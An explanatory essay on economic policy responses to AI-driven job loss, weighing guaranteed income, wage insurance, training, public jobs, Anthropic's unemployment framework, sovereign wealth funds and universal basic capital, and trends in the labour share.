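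Means testing saves less money when more people need help. If a fifth of the population needs it, four-fifths of the spending on a universal payment goes to people who don't, but if nine-tenths need it, only a tenth of the spending does, and checking everybody's income may not be worth the trouble. Korinek and Juelfs add that officials find capital income much harder to observe than wages, so means tests would work less well as income shifted to owners of capital. For now, they agree with Porter that existing programmes reach the needy more efficiently than a UBI would. The objection is therefore strong against a large UBI today, but much weaker against a negative income tax, which pays nothing to the well-off.

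### "It lets firms and governments off creating work"

The early supporters of a guaranteed income wanted jobs as well as cash, though some critics fear that once everyone has a cheque, nobody in power will care whether people have work. The 1964 committee also asked for at least $2 billion a year of public works, which it estimated would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, and for the training of 100,000 additional teachers a year. In 1966 the commissioners put strong demand for labour first, then government jobs for the long-term unemployed, starting with about 500,000, and only then income for families who still earned too little.

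Two committee members, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, dissented in a footnote. They believed that machines would fill the new jobs and that public works belonged to the old economy of scarcity. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) wrote that the latest machines could practically repair themselves. He thought there was little work left to create, and that one purpose of a guaranteed income was to free governments from the duty to create it. He was wrong about the 1960s, and a government that followed his advice would have given up on creating jobs just as millions were about to appear.

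The objection is most serious when cash replaces other programmes, as in Hern's plan for a single payment in place of most benefits, because a government short of money can use the payment to justify closing a training centre. Firms hire when a worker is worth more to them than she costs, with or without a guaranteed income. Korinek and Juelfs point out that a firm may profit from automating a job even when the neighbourhood loses more than the firm gains. A guaranteed income would support the people who lost those jobs, but it would not give the firm any reason to keep the jobs.

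## The case for protecting work and insuring workers

Many economists who take automation seriously would keep a guaranteed income only as a fallback or not adopt one. They would instead spend the money on people who lose their jobs, help them find new ones, and give firms reasons to keep and hire workers.

### Temporary help for people who lose their jobs

Half of unemployed Americans find a new job within three months, according to the Miami Herald, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the labour market absorbed workers displaced by earlier automation. If the same happens with AI, people who lose their jobs will need money for some months, and perhaps a new skill. Giving everyone an income for life would be an expensive way to meet those needs.

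A government budget of $100 billion a year would provide about $294 for each of 340 million Americans, or $20,000 for each of five million people who have lost their jobs. Kearney and Mogstad object to a UBI largely because it spreads money so thinly. Porter (2016) wrote in *Jobs threatened by machines* that a UBI made little sense in a country with plenty of work for most people to do. Paying for it would mean either dismantling the existing safety net or raising taxes to Scandinavian levels. Two days earlier, Swiss voters had heavily rejected a plan to pay every adult about $2,560 a month.

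The three-month figure is less reassuring than it seems, because it includes people such as a waitress who leaves one restaurant for another down the street. Marketplace (2024) cites research showing that people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs stay unemployed longer, earn much less afterwards and end up with less wealth.

The number of people who would need help depends on how AI affects employment. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the next 30 years. In one, AI destroys many jobs while new ones appear, and the number of workers ends up 2% lower than it would have been. In the most severe, it ends up 6% lower. Even then, 94 of every 100 people who would have had jobs still have them, which favours aiming help at the other six. But in that scenario all the extra income goes to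 owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution, and a programme for displaced workers would not help the 94 share in it.

### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks in most states. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) calls it the most direct and tested way to support displaced workers. Studies that Anthropic cites found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic, which is the usual objection to them. The studies also found that families' spending drops sharply when benefits run out.

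Many people besides new graduates never qualify for unemployment insurance. Applicants must have earned enough, generally over 12 months, and must be looking for work, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains. The rules also leave out contractors and the self-employed. Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility and triggers that extend payments automatically when layoffs rise. The United States has had an extended benefits program since 1970, but its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, states with old computer systems took months to implement these extensions.

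Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is the biggest obstacle. Many Americans get their coverage through an employer. Under a law called COBRA, a worker who loses her job can usually keep the plan for a time, but she has to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as her own. KFF, a health-policy research group, put the average premium for a family plan at about $27,000 in 2025. Someone who used to earn $1,000 a week and now gets $500 a week in benefits would receive $26,000 over a full year, which is less than that premium.

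### Wage insurance

When a worker loses her job and takes a worse-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference for a limited time. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) gives an example in which the payment is half the lost wages, up to $200 a week. For someone who earned $1,000 a week and can draw $500 in unemployment benefit, job offers compare as follows.

| New weekly wage | Loss | Wage insurance | Weekly income | Gain over unemployment benefit |
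|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $100 | $50 | $950 | $450 |
| $700 | $300 | $150 | $850 | $350 |
| $550 | $450 | $200 (the limit) | $750 | $250 |
| $400 | $600 | $200 (the limit) | $600 | $100 |

Without wage insurance, the $550 job would bring in only $50 a week more than staying unemployed, and the $400 job would leave her worse off. Brookings (2016) expects it to make people search more widely and return to work sooner. It should also lower the cost of hiring someone from another industry and training her on the job, since she can afford to start on lower pay.

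The United States tried this within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over who took lower-paid jobs could claim half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman and colleagues (2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. According to *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026), the insurance raised the probability of employment by between 8% and 17% and largely paid for itself through extra tax and lower spending on benefits.

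It is hard for wage insurance to pay for itself. Each week that the worker in the example spends in the $700 job instead of unemployed saves the government $500 in benefits and, if she pays a fifth of her wage in tax, brings in $140. For this to cover $10,000 of wage insurance, she would have to go back to work about 16 weeks sooner than she otherwise would have. That is plausible for people over 50, who often spend a long time out of work, but much less so for a 30-year-old who would have found a job in a month. Anthropic describes the evidence from similar schemes in Canada and Germany as less encouraging.

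The insurance would cost little compared with any universal payment. Brookings (2005) estimated that a national scheme would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, or about $25 for each American then at work. A larger wave of layoffs would cost more. If two million people a year took jobs paying $10,000 less, and the insurance covered half the loss for two years, four million people would be claiming at any time, at a cost of $20 billion a year. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* has since added details and costs to a proposal for protecting workers from disruption caused by AI.

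Wage insurance doesn't cover workers who keep their jobs, a gap that matters if pay grows more slowly without mass unemployment, as Krugman recently forecast. If software drives down the going rate for accountants, an accountant who keeps her job can't claim, however far her pay falls behind. The payments also stop after a couple of years, but pay for a skill that AI has made cheap will probably stay low.

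### Training

The case for training is strongest when an employer wants to hire the trainees. Anthropic reads the evidence as showing that ordinary government retraining has mixed results, whereas short programmes tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. These sector-based programmes often screen applicants, so their results may not hold for everyone who loses a job.

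Ordinary retraining programmes can disappoint, as Trade Adjustment Assistance shows. According to *Adjusting to Automation*, the programme had only about $2,000 per person for training, and 37% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. Solon and Gramm conclude that past programmes of this type did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else. An equally plausible explanation for the poor results is that $2,000 is too little to retrain a machinist as a nurse.

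Other proposals spend more per person. The think tank American Compass suggests paying employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). A million trainees would cost $10 billion a year. The paper also lists a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for automation, at about $700 million a year. That would come to $7,000 each for 100,000 workers, or $700 each for a million.

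More money for training would not solve the problem Leeds cloth workers raised in 1786, that they did not know what to train for. Cheng and Schaal say it is still unclear which industries workers should retrain for. Training also helps one applicant get ahead of another more reliably than it adds to the number of jobs, so it does little good when jobs are scarce.

### Steering technology and taxes towards jobs

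Governments can also try to change which machines firms build and buy. In a February 2026 paper that Conversable Economist summarises, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to encourage "pro-worker AI", meaning tools that make "human skills and expertise more valuable". They argue that AI is better suited to helping experts than to replacing them, because a tool that works alone, such as a spreadsheet, has to be nearly faultless. A tool that helps a skilled person can be useful without being perfect, because the person still makes the decisions, as a builder does when using a laser level.

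They worry that business habits will push AI towards replacing people anyway. They cite American hospitals as evidence that public money can redirect technology. About one in ten had electronic health records before a 2009 law brought in incentives and penalties, and almost all did within a decade. The example shows that governments can speed up adoption, but officials steering AI would also have to predict which tools will help workers and which will replace them.

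The claim that AI works best as a collaborator may not remain true either. Anthropic reported in 2025 that users of its Claude models were increasingly handing over whole tasks and collaborating less. If AI becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised, firms will need fewer experts to check its work.

Taxes are a less precise tool but require less foresight. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a clerk with a $50,000 salary costs her firm $53,825 before other benefits. If software can do her job for $52,000 a year, the firm saves $1,825 by replacing her, while the government loses $3,825 in employer's tax. Without the tax, employing her would be $2,000 cheaper than using the software. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about this kind of "so-so automation".

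A payroll-tax cut protects only jobs where a worker costs slightly more than the software that could replace them. If the software costs $5,000 a year, removing the tax won't save the job. When Sweden roughly halved a 31% payroll tax for young workers, their employment rose by only two to three percentage points (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019). Cuts also reduce the money available for pensions and health care for the old. American wages and salaries total $12.4 trillion, so each percentage point cut from the tax could cost up to $124 billion a year.

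American tax law also treats machines better than training. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, notes that a firm can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but faces limits on deducting the cost of training workers. She would make all job-related training fully and immediately deductible.

In a slump, Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, lets firms cut hours instead of staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Cheng and Schaal credit the scheme with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. Firms restored those hours when orders recovered. If software has taken over the work for good, the state would be paying people to wait for hours that won't return. Anthropic proposes tax credits for firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. This avoids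 some of that problem, though Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

### What work provides besides pay

People may want more from a job than money. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in that world, 39% chose guaranteed jobs and 31% chose a UBI.

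The gap was much wider when the firm asked about AI job losses without describing a world with almost no paid work left. For Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), it asked 6,594 people in March 2026 what the government should prioritise. Of these, 54% chose creating jobs and 17% chose direct income support. Part of that gap is probably due to wording, since the choice was between "good-paying jobs" and money for "basic needs", and a good wage is worth more than a basic payment even to someone who dislikes work.

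*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of playing down a finding that Americans are almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI. It also objects that the firm tested a political advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These complaints about the presentation are fair, but they do not bear on the choice between jobs and cash.

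In other surveys, people also prefer jobs when they have to choose. In Time's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026), a little over 1,000 people from 60 countries preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income by 52% to 39%, though the sample averaged fewer than 20 people per country. People tend to like both when they can support both. In 2017 the Pew Research Center found that six in ten Americans would favour a guaranteed income if machines came to do many human jobs, and 58% would favour a national programme paying people to do useful tasks.

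In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh into a group that received weekly cash, a group that received about the same sum for doing a job, and a control group. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a short time without pay.

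The refugees' willingness to work for nothing is striking because they were very poor. But they had few legal ways to earn a living and little else to fill the day, so any job was probably more valuable to them than it would be to someone with friends, hobbies and a choice of employers. The job was also temporary. The result shows that work can provide a benefit that an equal sum of money does not, but this may not be true of a night shift in a warehouse.

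### Public jobs

The surveys persuaded Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, that policymakers should design a workable job guarantee. He thinks retraining will help even less than it did in the past if there are fewer private jobs to train for. The Sling, a publication on economics and competition policy, also argues that people who lose their jobs to AI need replacement jobs, not only a paycheck. It adds that public employers give graduates an alternative to private ones, which helps them bargain for better pay.

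Edwards proposes a smaller programme that would let people who lose their jobs choose public employment instead of unemployment benefit. The government could start by expanding AmeriCorps, the national service programme, or by hiring people for the census. Cheng and Schaal report that a South Korean programme for people over 60 provided work for about 840,000 of them in 2021.

David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that public jobs did little or nothing to help people find regular work later, and sometimes made it harder. This is a serious criticism if public jobs are meant to lead to regular ones, but it matters less if few regular jobs remain and the aim is to provide useful work for its own sake.

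A public job costs more per person than a cash payment but goes to fewer people. A million jobs paying $40,000 a year, plus 25% for supervision and equipment, would cost $50 billion. A UBI of $12,000 for all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion before taxes recovered much of it from better-off people. In gross terms, the jobs would cost less than the UBI until there were about 80 million of them. Running even ten million well would be hard, because officials would have to find that much useful work, match it to people's abilities and decide what to do about those who did not turn up.

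### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to combine these measures in a framework for the United States. The framework ties the response to the unemployment rate, which was 4.3% at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for keeping and retraining staff |
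| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with automatic triggers, aid to hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who exhaust their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support for a large part of the workforce, new taxes, and possibly a UBI, a sovereign wealth fund or workers' stakes in AI companies |

Gizmodo points out that American unemployment reached about 10% in 1983 and 2009 and 25% in 1933, so the last level would be a worse catastrophe than the Great Depression. Even at that level, Anthropic does not commit to a UBI, and it says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. At around 10% unemployment, it would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided they apply to every firm, because a company that held back alone would lose business to its rivals.

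Under the framework, insurance could develop into a guaranteed income. Anthropic argues that if people stay out of work for years, it becomes harder to justify basing their benefits on their past earnings, so benefits should move towards a common floor. A government that pays the same sum to nearly everyone without work, with no end date, is running something close to a means-tested minimum income.

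The unemployment rate is a weak trigger, however, because it counts only people who are looking for work. In the most severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, unemployment rises by two percentage points while the share of adults working or looking for work falls by four points. The unemployment rate would rise from 4.3% to only 6.3%, far below Anthropic's second level, even though employment had fallen by 6% and all the extra income was going to owners. Anthropic says governments should also watch participation, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

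In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay published with the framework, Amodei accepts that wage insurance and incentives to avoid layoffs will be costly and inefficient, but expects productivity gains to offset the cost. He considers meaning and purpose ultimately more important than income, but doubts that policy can supply them directly. He thinks policy can slow job losses and support the people affected, which would give society time to work out the rest.

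Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it proposes to manage, and it was moving towards a public share sale when it published the plan, so like other AI companies it has an interest in dramatic forecasts. It also benefits from delays in taxing AI. In 2025 it listed taxes on computing and on AI output among its ideas for moderate disruption, without endorsing them, but in the 2026 framework levies on AI use are candidates only for the worst case. However, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the response, and the accompanying announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, commits $350 million to research and a fellowship programme.

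### "There may be no job to return to"

Supporters of a guaranteed income reply that insurance suits temporary job losses. In an ordinary recession, a welder can live on benefits until orders recover. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that waiting is useless if a whole industry disappears. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who move to a lower-paid job, so it can't help those who get no offers. Most of these programmes are also funded by taxes on work, so claims would rise as the number of people paying in fell.

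Porter accepted that a shortage of work would change his mind. He wrote that if machines could do nearly everything, it would hardly matter that a monthly cheque discouraged people from working.

The reply is much less persuasive while employers are still hiring. It is also weaker against public jobs than against insurance, because a government can create work when firms do not. At some point, though, those jobs would exist mainly to justify the wage.

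In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes preparing for both outcomes. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would give people who lose their jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If large-scale joblessness persisted, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee. She thinks the risk that payments discourage work is generally limited, and matters less when jobs are scarce. Her plan still requires governments to recognise when joblessness has become lasting, and people whose benefits have run out will need money before the statistics show this.

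## The case for sharing ownership instead of income

Wage insurance and retraining do nothing for people who keep their jobs while the gains from growth go to owners of capital. If income is going to come mainly from capital, the state could give people capital.

Shares would also act as insurance. A warehouse worker whose job goes to a robot loses her wages, but if she owns part of the companies that make and use robots, her shares will probably gain value at about the same time. Nearly half of American families own no shares, so they lack this protection.

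To share ownership, the state would first have to acquire shares. It could then hold them for everyone in a sovereign wealth fund or give them to individuals as universal basic capital.

### Where the shares come from

Trammell told Patel that the right approach was probably to raise a broad tax, for example on consumption, and buy shares with the money. He hoped governments would not instead seize part of whichever company everyone knew about. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also think consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue if AI displaces workers.

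Buying enough shares to live on would take a long time. At a 4% return, a person needs $300,000 of shares to receive $12,000 a year. For 340 million Americans that comes to $102 trillion, roughly four years of national income.

Companies can also pay a tax in shares. A firm with 97.5 million shares creates 2.5 million new ones and gives them to the fund, which then owns 2.5% of the firm. The firm spends no cash, which suits a young company without profits, and the existing owners bear the cost because they now own a smaller fraction. If the firm pays this tax every year and the fund never sells, then after *n* years

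fund's stake = 1 − 0.975^*n*

The fund's stake reaches 22% after ten years and passes 50% in the 28th year. A modest-looking annual tax would slowly nationalise every company that paid it, unless the fund sold its shares or passed them on to citizens.

Governments sometimes ask for shares in return for help. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the Trump administration demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel when it retired a Biden-era grant. The stake is now worth five times what the government paid. The administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies, but Intel's success is weak evidence of how those will turn out.

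Finally, the state can open an account for each child. Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the stock market, and the child cannot withdraw it before the year she turns 18. If it grows by 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $2,400 at 18 and $24,000 at 65. The program gives nothing to people already working, and because relatives can add money, children of richer parents will probably end up with much larger accounts.

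### Alaska's cheque and Norway's budget

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature cannot spend the fund's principal. The fund invests around the world and in 2025 held a little over $80 billion, or about $110,000 for each resident. Since 1982 it has paid an equal yearly dividend to everyone, including children, who has lived in the state for a full calendar year and intends to stay. Nobody can sell a share of the fund, and people who move away lose their claim.

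State law contains a formula for the dividend. It takes 21% of the fund's net income over five years and divides half of that among the people who qualify. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 640,000 recipients would get about $3,300 each. But in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was entitled to, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Politicians have decided the amount every year since. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, though the formula would have given well over $3,000. Most of the money drawn from the fund that year went to public services.

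Norway has put its oil and gas revenue into a fund since 1996. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner, or $2.1 trillion, roughly $375,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3% a year, and spends it through the ordinary budget instead of sending people cheques. Trammell and Ho regard this as closer to universal basic services, in which the state provides for people's needs free of charge.

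Three per cent of $375,000 is about $11,000 a year per person, close to the $12,000 guaranteed income in earlier examples. So a country can reach that level through shared ownership, but Norway needed three decades and enormous oil reserves to do it, and it has fewer people than Minnesota.

### How much control citizens get

In a June 2026 article, Trammell and Ho order the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital, leaving aside how the state raises money and how much it raises.

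| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, because owners choose to give |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same, plus the state's votes and dividends as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own votes and dividends as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Also a device for directing, stopping or destroying particular equipment |

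Shareholders have an advantage over people whose income is paid from taxes. If a company moves abroad, the government may lose the tax revenue from it, but its shareholders keep their dividends.

The argument for more control starts from history. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Ho suggest this may be partly because elites needed workers. Employers gained from having literate workers in cities, and those workers could organise and strike if denied the vote. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour might stop supporting them, and they could not pressure it by striking. The kill switch is meant to replace the strike, though Trammell and Ho admit that it may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks.

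They also give the case against this fear. Practically every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value highly, above all the old, but also disabled and destitute people. They see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. Rich people's taxes fund the courts and tax inspectors that make other rich people pay, and this arrangement might survive even if nobody had a job.

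The evidence from pensions is weaker than it looks, though. Old people vote in large numbers, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Rich owners of robots would not expect to need a basic income. Support for people disabled from birth is better evidence, because most people who pay for it know they will never claim it.

Ownership depends on the state too, since a government that can cancel a cheque can also pass a law to confiscate shares. The strongest reason to think shares are safer is that the rich rely on the same property law, so confiscating ordinary people's shares would alarm them as well. This protection weakens if the state issues restricted shares that only ordinary citizens hold. Alaska's dividend never had this protection, since Walker could halve the payment without taking anybody's property.

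Universal basic capital may also give people less control than its place in the table suggests. An index fund's manager normally votes on the shares the fund holds, so a child with a Trump Account has a claim on companies' profits but no vote at their annual meetings.

A further objection is that people who want capital could buy it with their basic income. Trammell and Ho list three reasons why the state might provide it directly:

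- people may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages;
- if a few people own nearly everything, their power may harm everyone else, so each person's shares also protect her neighbours;
- one large fund may invest, and vote, more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

### Altman's proposals since 2021

In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, and proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the cash and shares to every adult. People could do what they liked with each payment, but could not sell or borrow against future ones.

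Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed both would double within a decade. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He expected the tax itself to reduce the value of shares and land, so he estimated a payment of about $13,500 a year.

Altman later also proposed "universal basic compute", which the Berggruen Institute describes as giving everyone access to a portion of a powerful AI system that they could use, sell or donate. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a public wealth fund and dividends for citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week* (2026). At the end of that month Altman said his belief in UBI had weakened, and Weeks quotes him as preferring "collective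 ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

This was less of a reversal than it sounded, since the 2021 plan already handed out shares. The bigger change is the source of the shares. The 2021 plan would have legally required every large company and landowner to pay. In 2025, according to Semafor, Altman offered to cede some of OpenAI's own equity to the Trump administration, and had in mind a mixture of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the stake under discussion at 5%.

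A 5% gift would be worth little to each citizen. If the leading AI companies were together worth $5 trillion and all of them joined in, the fund would have $250 billion, or about $735 per American. A 4% return on that is $29 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a government stake in AI companies to pay people $1,000 a year, Fortune reported in June. At the same return, that would take $8.5 trillion of shares. Companies can also decline to donate, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026) describes Anthropic as not taking part in the plan.

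### Which companies, and how early

Giving people a stake in today's leading AI companies would not share the gains from AI if other companies ended up making the profits. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic went to zero and some little-known robotics company took its place. Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, agreed that choosing what to put in people's portfolios is "the problem of universal basic capital".

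An index fund doesn't have to choose companies, because it buys a little of everything on the stock exchange. But it can't buy companies before they are listed, and successful companies now stay private for longer. Amazon was worth less than half a billion dollars when it listed in 1997, so ordinary investors could share in nearly all of its growth. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and was still private. If a company grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion before it lists and then doubles in value, its early backers end up with 2,000 times their money, while the index fund doubles its money.

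This is a reason to prefer one large public fund to individual accounts, since a fund can buy into private companies as big investors do, and Alaska's fund already does. It is also the best argument for a tax paid in shares, which would apply to private companies too, although officials would have to estimate their value without a market price.

Shares can also lose value. Norway's fund lost 14% in 2022, but a state can spread such losses over many years, which is harder for a person on her own. If she draws $12,000 a year from $300,000 of shares and their price halves, as American share prices did between 2007 and 2009, she is then drawing 8% a year of what remains and could run out. Unemployment also rose to 10% in that crash. Shares are good insurance against robots that make companies richer, but they protect people poorly in an ordinary recession, when jobs and share prices fall together.

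### If people sell

In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher of the same value, to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell the vouchers at once, and many sold for very little because inflation was destroying their savings. Within a few years, a small group of buyers owned much of Russian industry.

The obvious protection is to forbid sales, as Alaska does in effect, but then someone who loses her job can't sell her share to support herself. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, suggest a compromise for countries where households already save a lot. People could withdraw part of their savings early, perhaps a third, but only after the government declared a long spell of high unemployment. Where households save little, they want policy to raise saving,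 especially among self-employed people whom welfare covers poorly. That could help people who still earn wages, but it would come too late for those who have already lost them.

### A government that owns what it regulates

Abdullahi notes that a public stake in OpenAI could create a conflict of interest for the officials who regulate it. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the treasury $5 billion. Voters might also oppose the rule if the shares paid for a popular dividend.

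But ministers can also use the state's votes as a shareholder to win favours or punish enemies. Robert Reich is an example of how much people's views of state ownership depend on who is in charge. Knight records that he has listed a fund owning half of all AI shares among ways to share the gains, yet Wilkins and Tucker say he likened Trump's purchases of company stakes to Nazism. Wilkins and Tucker point out that public bodies own part or all of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. They favour public stakes as a way to give people a say over how AI companies change work and public life, though they complain that the Trump deals involved little or no public debate.

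Norway limits the danger by investing its fund only abroad and taking no more than 10% of any company's votes. Even so, in November 2025 its parliament suspended new exclusions on ethical grounds while it reviewed the rules, partly out of fear that the fund might have to sell large American technology companies. The United States could not easily copy this arrangement, because American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets and include most of the leading AI firms.

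The anthropologist Jason Hickel wants much more public control. In a thread of 8 December, Hickel (2026) calls a basic income an unacceptable answer to mass unemployment caused by AI. He argues that all of humanity produced AI, so the public should own it and manage it democratically. Supporters of a basic income also appeal to this common inheritance. But Hickel asks how people could enforce a right to the payment without owning anything, and why the present owners should decide what happens to the rest of the money. If a company makes $100 and the state takes $20 for a basic income, the owners still choose how to invest the other $80, and that choice shapes how the economy develops.

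Hickel adds, correctly, that Thomas Paine offered his payments as an alternative to taking land back from its owners. But Paine's plan was a single grant at 21 and a pension from 50, which falls short of a basic income.

Hickel's point about the $80 reflects a real difference between income and ownership, and an Alaskan-style dividend would not remove it either. His point about enforcement is weaker, because collective ownership needs enforcing too. Officials would run the companies on the public's behalf, and people without jobs would depend on them as much as they would on officials who send out cheques. His proposal also excludes the private shareholder votes that make universal basic capital harder for one government to take over.

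### Whether ownership would save jobs

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper, gives another reason to share ownership with workers. In its model, a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings on wages but shares the resulting loss of sales with other firms, so each firm automates more than is best for firms as a group. The paper finds that a UBI does not correct this, because it doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. Giving workers equity corrects part of the problem, and only a tax on automation corrects all of it.

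The result depends on lost spending being a serious problem. Imas told Patel that a collapse in demand was unlikely because owners can spend the money on machines, which is much the same reason Korinek and Juelfs gave against Ford. If owners do this, this argument for worker equity is weaker.

### Cash first, capital later

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, published in July by Google DeepMind's institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven economic policies by how much agency and democratic power they give people, how well they protect welfare, whether they would last across different futures, and how feasible they are. These standards can conflict. Alaska's dividend was feasible and popular but proved easy to cut, whereas a portfolio in each citizen's name would be harder to take away but would need many years to grow.

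A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, rates 24 measures and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated system of several agents produced the ratings, so they are structured judgements, not evidence of what happened when governments tried the measures.

Imas gave Patel a similar reason for starting with cash. A negative income tax guarantees people a minimum income as soon as it becomes law, while universal basic capital would not produce returns in time for someone who loses her job in six months. He expects countries to need several policies at once. But he also worries that people who depend on a cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, which would be true of a negative income tax too. A government could pay the cash now and buy shares in people's names each year while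 they still have wages to tax, so that they would have another income if a later government stopped the cheques.

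## Whether income is moving to capital and jobs are disappearing

Giving people shares makes the most sense if income is moving to shareholders, and a guaranteed income is most urgent if people can no longer find work that pays. Workers' share of income in the United States has clearly fallen, though economists disagree about how much and why. The evidence that machines are reducing the number of jobs is much weaker, and most of it concerns less capable machines than those sold today.

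### The American figures

In the first quarter of 2000, workers received 63.9% of the output of American businesses outside farming, according to the newsletter Popular Information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, then a record low. In November it published a third-quarter share of 53.0%, which it revised to 52.7% in December.

Revisions can be as large as the quarterly changes that make headlines. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives the same series as an index, and converting it back into percentages shows that by November the bureau had raised its second-quarter figure to about 53.4%. But revisions are unlikely to undo a fall of 11 points. The sector produces about three-quarters of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion, so 11 points equal about $2.8 trillion a year.

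Economy-wide measures of employees' share of income have also fallen. International Business Times reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half of gross domestic income.

### What the figures count

The official labor share values output at the prices customers pay and relies on an estimate of self-employed people's pay. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) reviews several accounting choices that change the result.

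American statisticians used to treat the software a company bought as an ordinary expense, like electricity, but now treat it as an investment. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on software, has $10 million left after paying for that and its other supplies, and pays $6 million in wages. Under the old rule its labour share is 60%. Under the new rule the software isn't counted as a cost, so the firm's output is $11 million and its labour share is 54.5%, though wages are the same. Dongya Koh and colleagues recalculated the American labour share under the old rule and found it low, but within the range of the past century.

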